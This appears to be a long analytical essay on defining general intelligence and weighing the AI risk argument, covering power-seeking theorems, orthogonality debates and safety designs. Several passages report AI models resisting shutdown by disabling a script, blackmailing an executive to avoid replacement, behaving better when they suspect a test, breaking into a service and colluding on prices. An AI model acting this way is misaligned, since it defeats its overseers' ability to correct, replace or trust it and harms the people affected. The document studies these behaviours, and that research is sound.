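For his next objection, he supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the theorems' reasoning, most arrangements of rewards would send the agent to Dreamland, which would solve the problem. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. The arcade of identical shops has the same flaw. The best reply is to count only outcomes that the agent values differently, but the theorems would then need information about the agent's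 values, which they were meant to do without.

His last objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by rearranging rewards. The bus driver values feeding her customers far more than poisoning them, and swapping the two values on paper doesn't show that she could easily have become a poisoner. A trained system's goals aren't drawn at random either. Tarsney replies that developers would need to be very confident, before releasing a system, that training had removed any tendency to seek power. He is unsure how hard that will be, and adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

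Thorstad is more optimistic about training, partly because language models understand morality well. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does as an agent. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could probably have explained why people shouldn't do that.

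Thorstad also doubts that language models would repeat a well-known failure in which a simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Yet GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, sometimes made a similar mistake by fetching the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid. Thorstad is right, though, that no known case of a goal going wrong comes close to the catastrophic scale his opponents' argument requires.

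### Skills acquired after the test

It follows from the definition that a test of a system's present skills can't show the limit of its future ones, because the system can acquire new competencies. How far and how fast its skills can grow is an empirical question. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a better working memory and notes from another model each raised scores sharply without changing any weights. A dangerous skill might take much longer to learn than a game, or require laboratory practice that a language model can't get.

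Another limit is statistical. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the system and its situation stay the same after release, and learning can make that assumption false.

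A system's situation can change even if its skills don't. Bostrom warns that an agent may cooperate only because cooperation currently serves its goal, and stop when it finds a better way to achieve that goal. Tests run while cooperation still served the goal would have revealed no problem.

Testers can reduce the problem by giving a system two weeks and a library and measuring how much of a dangerous skill it acquires, rather than only checking whether it already has the skill. They can also recommend retesting whenever the harness changes. A developer who keeps the weights fixed and erases all notes between sessions prevents the system from accumulating skills by itself, though users may save its notes and give them back.

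### Resources and the scale of harm

By definition, a system that can acquire resources can do more than its starting resources allow. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine for a year, a cap on its starting budget would have limited its spending at first, but no longer by the end of the year. A developer who wants a lasting limit has to control the accounts, computers and contracts that the system can obtain later.

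The definition doesn't settle whether more resources mean more harm. That depends partly on how well the system does against people who resist, and judging by the newsroom shop, that version still did this poorly. It also depends on whether the system's gains come at anyone's expense. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so agreeable that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

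Even then, an agent may stop well short of eliminating its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the general worry about convergence seriously, but they compare AI systems to countries, which often seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

The argument for unlimited acquisition is strongest when an agent gives up almost nothing to acquire more. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence without rivals that launches one self-copying spacecraft to gather resources from star after star. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material for defences. Tarsney similarly finds that near-absolute power would attract most agents, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. In a world of many competing powers, much like the present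 one, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, so his results predict much less about whether an agent will seek it.

### The missing premise

An agent can have all the abilities in the definition and use them only for small jobs, so the definition alone doesn't imply a large-scale danger. That conclusion also needs the premise that the agent wants something big enough, for long enough, that power over people would help.

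Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a useful breakdown in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, which includes considering long sequences of actions;
- consequentialism, or choosing plans by the value of their outcomes;
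- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence, or being unified behind the plan one judges best;
- flexibility, or adapting plans as circumstances change.

The definition includes planning and flexibility, and it implies some coherence, since pursuing a goal through many setbacks requires it. But it doesn't require large-scale goals. The bus driver's plans cover one shop and perhaps twenty years, though she could have the same abilities and want to control the world's bread market.

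*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) limits its argument to systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

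A system that meets the definition has the ability to plan in this way, and could probably acquire strategic awareness as it could any other knowledge. It needn't have advanced capability, since the definition doesn't require it to outperform anyone. And a system can meet all three conditions with objectives that power wouldn't serve, so Carlsmith treats power-seeking as a separate premise. His argument has six, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

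| By 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

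Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The definition mainly supports the first line of the table, and most of the doubt is about the lines below it.

Bostrom thinks that even a small goal might not limit what an agent does. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, and acquire more resources to check better. He adds that this happens only if the agent can get those resources without giving up anything it values. An agent that also valued finishing on time, or leaving other people's property alone, would stop.

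Large goals are more likely to come from people. A company may tell an agent to keep its profits growing for years, and training on week-long tasks may reward systems for persisting when someone gets in the way. Developers could instead separate planning from acting or give agents only short jobs, since the definition doesn't require any particular choice.

### Experiments on goals nobody requested

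Several groups have tested whether models adopt instrumental goals without being asked. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models easy maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that a script would shut down their computer before they could finish. Some models edited or disabled the script, and one did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

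Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers clearly stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This is good evidence against a strong desire to survive. It doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, since a model that disables a script to finish its maths is treating continued operation as a means to an end. But the result suggests that a clear instruction could outweigh that reason in these models.

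Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. In another version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it said it was in a test. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, test results will make releasing it look safer than it is.

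Both studies used models that are now old, so their rates don't apply to current ones. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's experiment on unauthorised targets shows how much models can differ.

More recently, in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied whether training itself increases such behaviour. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. They gave 16 of the copies the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o, another model, judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning of that kind.

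| Stage of training | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in RLVR and then fell well below its starting level. In a preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, the final rate of 22.4% was also below the starting rate of 35.5%. Harmful wording in some of the tasks didn't explain the pattern.

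The fall is probably real for these tasks, but the exact rates are uncertain. With 76 tasks, one changed answer moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Judgments from a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. The study also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens. RLVR often makes models reason longer, so some later answers may have been cut off before they included the model's chosen action.

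Alparslan and colleagues note that what a model writes doesn't establish that it holds a matching goal. The result also doesn't refute instrumental convergence. Money and escaping oversight do little to help a model solve a maths problem with a checkable answer, so training had little reason to reward pursuing them. Training agents to run a business for months would be a better test, because such resources would help with that task.

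### How a definition sets the scope of a safety plan

Google DeepMind's safety plan shows how the choice of definition affects practical work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a grade from *Levels of AGI* to set its scope. It covers systems up to "Exceptional AGI", which match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It does not cover systems that far outperform every human.

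The plan sorts risks by their cause. In misuse, a user directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. The plan leaves aside honest mistakes and structural risks, in which many people and systems interact badly without any one of them being at fault. Misuse and misalignment are the two ways a system that can pursue any goal might get a bad one, so this part of the plan would also suit the definition used here.

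Shah and colleagues propose countering misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities early, then restricting access, monitoring use and securing the model against theft. To counter misalignment, they propose training the model to have good goals and using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if that training fails. These measures would contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

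The plan also assumes that capabilities will improve fairly gradually as developers add computing power and research effort, which would let them test safety methods on weaker systems first. If general intelligence arrived all at once, as Ruthenis expects, those tests would be less informative.

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by economic value, so a safety plan limited to AGI in that sense could leave out a system that was excellent at deception and hacking but mediocre at office work. DeepMind also grades systems by their performance across many tasks, although its measures against misuse address dangerous capabilities one at a time.

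A system that performed like an average professional, but kept learning and could raise its own money, might meet every part of the definition used here even if it fell below DeepMind's top grade. A safety plan for such a system would need to specify how often to retest it, who may add to its tools and memory, and how much money and computing power it can acquire before a person has to approve more.

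## Whether the risk argument uses one meaning of intelligence

An argument can fail even when all its premises sound true, because a word changes meaning between them. For example, someone might argue that anyone who can get enough dough can open a bakery, that anyone with flour and water can get enough dough, and that anyone with flour and water can therefore open a bakery. "Dough" means money in the first premise and a bread mixture in the second. A reader can catch this shift by replacing the word with one definition throughout and checking each premise again. The second premise is false if "dough" always means money, and the first is false if it always means a bread mixture.

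Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that the standard argument for AI risk has this fault. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is realistic, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligent system should be able to as well. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a goal without questioning it. Their table pairs each meaning with each claim, and the question marks are theirs:

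| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone could threaten humanity, because the best chess programs are far better than people and harmless. Such a program has information only about the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as the fact that more computing power would help it win. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames and consider it a mark of general intelligence. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

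Once a system can change frames, they see no reason why it would stop before it reached ethics. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program, and list thoughts that the risk argument seems to allow it and thoughts that the argument seems to rule out. These are some of them:

| Allowed | Ruled out |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent. | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery. |
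| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for my actions. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous system has to change frames. The definition also requires this, because an agent can't acquire missing resources without looking beyond its immediate task. But the general in their example changes frames to win the war, and she never has to ask whether the war is worth winning. A system could have all her skill and still never ask whether its final goal is worth pursuing.

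Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a superintelligence nothing to discover by reflecting. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about AI have neither stated this assumption nor justified it. Defenders could also say that a system might understand what is right but have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon think this claim would need a lot of support and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

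Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that the orthogonality thesis already allows for a gap between understanding and motivation. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and still want only to make paperclips. If so, AlphaGo+++ could have every thought in the right-hand column, at least as a thought about what morality requires, and not act on any of them.

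### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had mentioned four things a defender of the risk argument might say about intelligent agents, and he takes each in turn:

- **They can't reflect on their goals.** He rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition exceeds people in virtually every domain, including this one.
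- **They can reflect but wouldn't.** They would certainly think about their instrumental goals, since planning requires it. He leaves open how often they would think about their final goals, which may depend on their design.
- **They would reflect but never revise their goals.** He thinks this is nearly true, with some exceptions.
- **They would revise their goals but not act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

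His claim about revision matters most. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs some standard for "better". It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. If U is its present goal, U′ is the new one and E stands for an expected value, it changes only if

E[U if it adopts U′] > E[U if it keeps U]

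The AI compares keeping its goal with changing it by the number of paperclips each would produce. If keeping the goal would lead to a billion paperclips and changing it would lead to a thousand, the AI keeps it.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if a machine changed its goal for this reason, making paperclips was never its final goal. Its final goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

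Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. AlphaGo+++ can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means Go games won, the claim is false, and a more intelligent system should be less likely to believe it, just as it should be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon presumably meant "utility" in a moral sense. Häggström replies that the program could then accept that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure, and not care.

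His rule assumes that an agent judges the future by the goal it has now. An online debate about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* was partly about this assumption. An agent could instead judge each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. Such an agent wouldn't protect its goals, but one participant pointed out that it would want to replace them immediately with very easy ones. Southan, a co-author of the paper, accepted in the debate that AIs could plausibly judge the future by their present goals. The paper denies only that instrumental rationality alone would make an agent preserve its goals. Häggström's reply therefore depends on both how intelligent an agent is and how developers build or train it.

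### When an agent would change its goal

In Häggström's own exception, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. It orders the captive to adopt the same goal. If the captive refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. If the captive obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the captive changes its goal.

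Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many cases of this kind. They expect most of them to meet three conditions: the agent believes the change will serve its present goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. For example, two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly changed itself to hate receiving less than $80, the other will probably give it $80. If both have done this, they will get nothing.

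A series of such changes can end in disaster for the original goal. In another of their examples, an AI that wants only paperclips joins one that wants only thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two products equally. Then a powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 of each product, while giving in would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, war scores

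½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

and giving in scores

½ × 0 + ½ × 300 = 150

The former paperclip maker gives in, although war would have scored 100 and giving in 0 under its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest it could have protected itself by agreeing to the first change only on condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original goal.

These cases are exceptions to the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal in every environment, but they don't refute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. Miller and colleagues think the full thesis applies to an AI far more powerful than anyone else, the situation that worries people most, because such an AI has no need to bargain. The changes in these cases result from threats and deals rather than ethical insight, so they give little support to the hope that reflection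 would make a system good.

### How much depends on moral realism

Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if three claims were all true:

- Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (a form of cognitivism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a form of internalism).

He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumed that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. The three claims together would make that assumption doubtful.

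So his reply doesn't require him to reject moral realism, though he is sceptical of it. Someone who believes in moral truths can accept the reply by denying that every intelligent agent could learn them or would act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41% toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

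Dung also argues that internalism, as philosophers usually understand it, wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist concludes that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, but that doesn't prevent the deaths. This doesn't refute Häggström's combination, which stipulates that the machine learns the truth and acts on it, but it shows that the combination requires more than the internalism in the survey.

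Acting on moral truth might not be good for humans either. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of a world in which maximising pleasure is the correct morality. A superintelligence that followed this morality would turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the three claims lowers the risk but does not remove it. For example, suppose the risk is zero if all three claims are true and 10% otherwise. If there is a one in four chance that all three are true, the risk is 7.5%.

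### Supplied goals and chosen goals

The dispute raises the question of whether "any goal" means only goals that someone supplies or also goals that the system chooses and revises. Most definitions fit the first reading. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that AGI is usually a claim about capability, which leaves open what goals a system pursues. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) lists several definitions about achieving goals, including those of Legg and Hutter and of Goertzel, but also one by Roli and colleagues, who think a truly general AI must "identify and refine its goals autonomously".

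Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better. He notes that engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human guidance, but he reserves "fully autonomous" for an agent that can change its goals. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on his article, he expects the system's values to control these changes.

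*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for such a system:

next goal = f(G, S, Δ, E)

G is the present goal, S is the situation as the system sees it, and Δ is the gap between them. E contains standards such as ethical rules and users' preferences. Suppose an agent running a bakery aims to bake 500 loaves a day but sells only 300, and one of its standards is to avoid waste. It lowers its goal to 300, but the standard and the rule f stay the same, and the agent didn't choose either of them. Häggström makes the same point in reply to Lindenfors, arguing that what looks like a change of final goal may come from a deeper goal that hasn't changed.

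We can now rewrite the risk argument with the definition in place of "intelligence". The first premise becomes that a system far better than people at evaluating, planning and acquiring what it lacks is realistic, and that people might be unable to control it. "Might" is enough for a conclusion about risk. The second becomes that this ability can go with any final goal. What survives depends on the reading:

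| Reading of "any goal" | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies the goal | Survives if the system could resist correction | Survives | There is a risk if the goal is harmful and large enough |
| The system revises goals by whatever standards it has | Survives | Survives for standards, though some goals may not last | There is a risk, but the goals are harder to predict |
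| The system moves toward moral truth and acts on it | Survives | Fails | The risk doesn't follow, unless morality favours human extinction |

On the first reading, a person can supply the goal without staying in control. Calderonio imagines an automatic car factory that does nothing until a person presses the start button. When a part is missing, the machines redesign the car and carry on. He argues that the purpose still comes from a human, which matters for deciding who is responsible. But the factory can't stop until it finishes or fails, so the person who starts it has no control over what happens next.

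The second reading allows a position between Häggström's view and that of his opponents. Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an AI's changing goals as a path that may settle at certain points. If the orthogonality thesis holds, nearly any goal could be such a point, while the three moral claims together would leave only one. There could also be a moderate number, some good for people and some bad, in which case developers would have to start the system near a good one.

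The first reading fits the definition best, since the definition covers skill at pursuing goals, not the choice of goals. An agent that revises its goals can also meet the definition. On this reading, both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense, so Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't defeat this version of the argument. The objection would succeed on the third reading, but that reading adds a claim about motivation that the definition doesn't contain.

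### Intelligence that depends on values

Another objection is that intelligence cannot be separated from values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the two evolved together in living things because animals had to notice what mattered for their survival. Values filter for what is relevant, and without them an agent would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 options at each of 60 turns, for example, has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

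Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they choose plausible continuations of a text. They learned what is plausible from human writing, so they absorbed human values along with human knowledge. A model that designed a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if the method worked, because the idea is too alien to what it learned. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

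The best reply is that a filter only has to suit the agent's goal. Chess programs ignore nearly all of those sequences by concentrating on promising moves, and a move is promising if it helps to win at chess. A program for suicide chess would need a different filter, but that filter wouldn't have to reflect kinder values. Dung points out that refuting the orthogonality thesis means showing that certain abilities require particular final goals. Reinforcement learning suggests that they don't, because developers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, including the points that some video game agents collect by going round in circles. He leaves open whether this is also true of the broad abilities a superintelligence would need.

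Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about which values language models are likely to have. Models trained on human writing start with many human values, so that training is unlikely to produce a paperclip maximiser. But human writing also describes blackmail and theft, and Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in most runs of Anthropic's experiment. Heylighen expects guardrails to prevent such obvious wrongs, so he too relies on more than the values a model learns from text.

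He also argues that no agent could pursue a goal like removing every obstacle, because the list of obstacles, from hurricanes to nesting birds, would never end. But an agent doesn't need a complete list. The bus driver can lock her shop against burglars without thinking of everything else that could ruin her.

Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that copy themselves. He warns that if selection favoured the agents that spread best, they could evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity. He therefore accepts that an intelligent system could have values that conflict with ours, which is all the risk argument needs from the orthogonality thesis.

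Bennett objects to the separation for a different reason. He notes that Legg and Hutter's definition treats intelligence as separable from goals, which amounts to endorsing the orthogonality thesis. His own account considers the software, body and environment together, and treats a system's purpose as what it does. On this view, we can't imagine a system with another goal while keeping its intelligence fixed, so the second premise no longer makes sense as written. But the worry doesn't depend on that wording, because a system that can complete a very wide range of tasks may complete some that harm people. The separation is also a useful approximation for current models, since a user can give a model a new goal by changing the prompt, without changing its weights or hardware.

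## Whether one agent must have all the abilities

Whether or not Bennett is right about purposes, a tester has to decide what counts as part of the system under test. This is easy for the bus driver who opens a bakery, because she is one person. An AI product has no such obvious boundary, so a tester could assess a model, a model with its harness, a team of agents, or the whole process by which a company develops and runs its models.

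### Choosing what to assess

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on whether we judge the model alone or together with its harness, the software around it. A model alone keeps nothing it learns once a session ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. To update such a model, its developers have to retrain it on everything it already learned plus the new material. A harness can store notes for the model, and a better harness also raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

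The company goes further, because it decides what the next model should learn, gathers the data and trains it. The developer therefore carries out most of the lasting learning in today's AI. But a company also employs people, who meet the definition without any AI, so a pass for the company doesn't show whether its software would pass. To find that out, the tester would have to list the decisions that people make and check which ones the software could take over.

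A tester can sensibly start with the smallest unit that somebody can put to work. The tester can then add what the unit will have in real use, such as a memory, a bank account or other agents, and report which version passed.

### A team that passes although its members fail

Suppose a firm builds a team of four programs to open the bakery in Porto.

| Program | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
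| Surveyor | Reports on streets, permits, prices and what the team lacks | Decide what to do about it |
| Planner | Turns a report and a goal into a list of steps | Act, or remember yesterday |
| Trainer | Builds a specialist program for a given task | Tell which tasks matter |
| Buyer | Applies for loans, orders goods and hires people from a list | Work out what belongs on the list |

A short script connects them. It stores the goal as a line of text and sends the surveyor's report to the planner. It then sends the list of missing skills to the trainer and the list of missing resources to the buyer, and repeats this after each result. When a bank refuses the loan, the surveyor reports it and the planner suggests a smaller shop. If the firm changes the goal to "organise a chess tournament", the same programs work on that instead.

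The team meets the definition if it can evaluate, plan and acquire competencies across the chosen goals. None of the programs meets it, and the script has no intelligence.

A tester has to run the whole team to find out how well it will do, because a tester can't tell from the members' separate scores. Information gets lost when one member hands work to another, and these losses compound over many handoffs just as errors do over many steps.

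### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler argued for this kind of arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), well before language models became agents. He describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In humans, that ability and the skills it produces share one brain, so learning to program seems different in kind from programming. In software, he argues, learning is one more capability. Developing a skill means building a system that has it, and the system that does the building needn't change, as with the trainer in the bakery team.

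Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns well and an expert intelligent because of what she can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, she could still solve problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system, releasing a fixed version, and using the experience of many copies to build the next version.

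In what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, each service does a limited job for a client, and one of the services develops new services. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job ends when it delivers the text. Gathering money or resisting shutdown would only interfere with that job. Drexler draws this point from the orthogonality thesis, which allows a very high level of intelligence to be combined with a small, short-term goal.

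Together, the services clearly acquire competencies. It is less clear whether they acquire resources, since each service works with what its client provides. The collection meets the whole definition only if some service can also raise money. Drexler warns that the arrangement could help people build dangerous agents or addictive products, and he calls for further study of when a set of services might start to behave like an agent.

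He was right that developers would keep learning centralised. His claim that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value has held up much less well. He expected that translation, theorem proving and computer security could easily be separate systems, but companies have built general models and sold them as agents. The same Astra model plays unfamiliar games, steers robots and completes freelance projects. This is probably partly because a customer with one general model doesn't have to choose and connect a dozen services.

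### General intelligence that nobody designed

Drexler's services have developers and clients. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider a less orderly possibility, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that nobody planned as a whole. They call this patchwork AGI. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, which has to produce the report, asks B to find company filings, C to extract the figures and D to analyse the trends, then writes the summary.

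The argument for a network of agents is mainly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so cheaper specialists will find customers, and standard protocols let agents discover and hire one another. General ability might build up slowly as agents join the network, or jump when somebody introduces a better coordinator. It might also emerge without a coordinator if agents buy skills from each other. A network that hired people for narrow or physical tasks would still count as generally intelligent in a weaker sense, provided it set the objectives itself.

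A general intelligence made up of many agents would have no launch date, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve a wide enough range of tasks that none of their members can solve alone. A group usually gets more computing time than any one member, which may explain part of its advantage. Suppose the best member solves 30 tasks out of 100 and the group solves 75. If that member would solve 60 with the group's computing time, combining different skills accounts for only 15 of the extra 45.

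Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most had time horizons under three hours. Single models now complete some tasks that take a person a working week, so one agent could well meet the definition before a patchwork of agents does. There is more support for the economic argument. Agno's small model played games well and cheaply once it had a stronger model's notes. Tomašev and colleagues also warned that agents in a market might collude, and in the vending machine simulation Claude Opus 4.6 did arrange with its rivals to keep prices high.

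### Leaving the goals out

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing the pursuit of goals from the most capable part of the system. Their design, Scientist AI, has one component that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions with probabilities. They want Scientist AI to help human scientists, check the actions of riskier agents, and support research on building smarter systems safely.

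They trace unwanted goals to two common training methods. Imitating human text can pass on human goals, including self-preservation. Training by reward can go wrong the way training a bear can. A cub performs tricks for fish, but a grown grizzly may realise it can simply take the fish.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work out the theory for the central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its training data would separate facts from things people have said. For example, the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" would enter as a record that someone wrote it, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

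A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds it, p₀:

excess = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The system withholds the answer if the excess is above a threshold. For example, if releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 2%, the excess is about 3.0, so a threshold of 2 would block it. The same threshold would allow an answer that raised the probability from 50% to 80%, because that excess is about 1.4. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider how likely the harm already is.

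The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. To get serious harm past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would push it toward that pattern. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, the researchers list requirements for separating facts from statements but don't provide a finished algorithm. The proof also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes.

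The Predictor alone doesn't meet the definition because it pursues nothing. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a fuller system in which outside software receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor estimates their consequences. That software could be very simple:

chosen action = the action a with the highest P(goal | a)

This line turns a predictor into a planner. If the Predictor gives the bakery a 70% chance of opening in May with an electric oven and 20% with a gas one, the line picks the electric oven. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. The advantage of their design is that the goal would be written in code that people can read, change and put a guardrail around.

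### Can the goals stay out?

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rejects the idea that an AGI's abilities can be separated. Ruthenis thinks developers can't remove an AGI's ability to plot while keeping its engineering skill, just as they can't build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. On this view, any system without the dangers of AGI would also be useless for intellectual progress.

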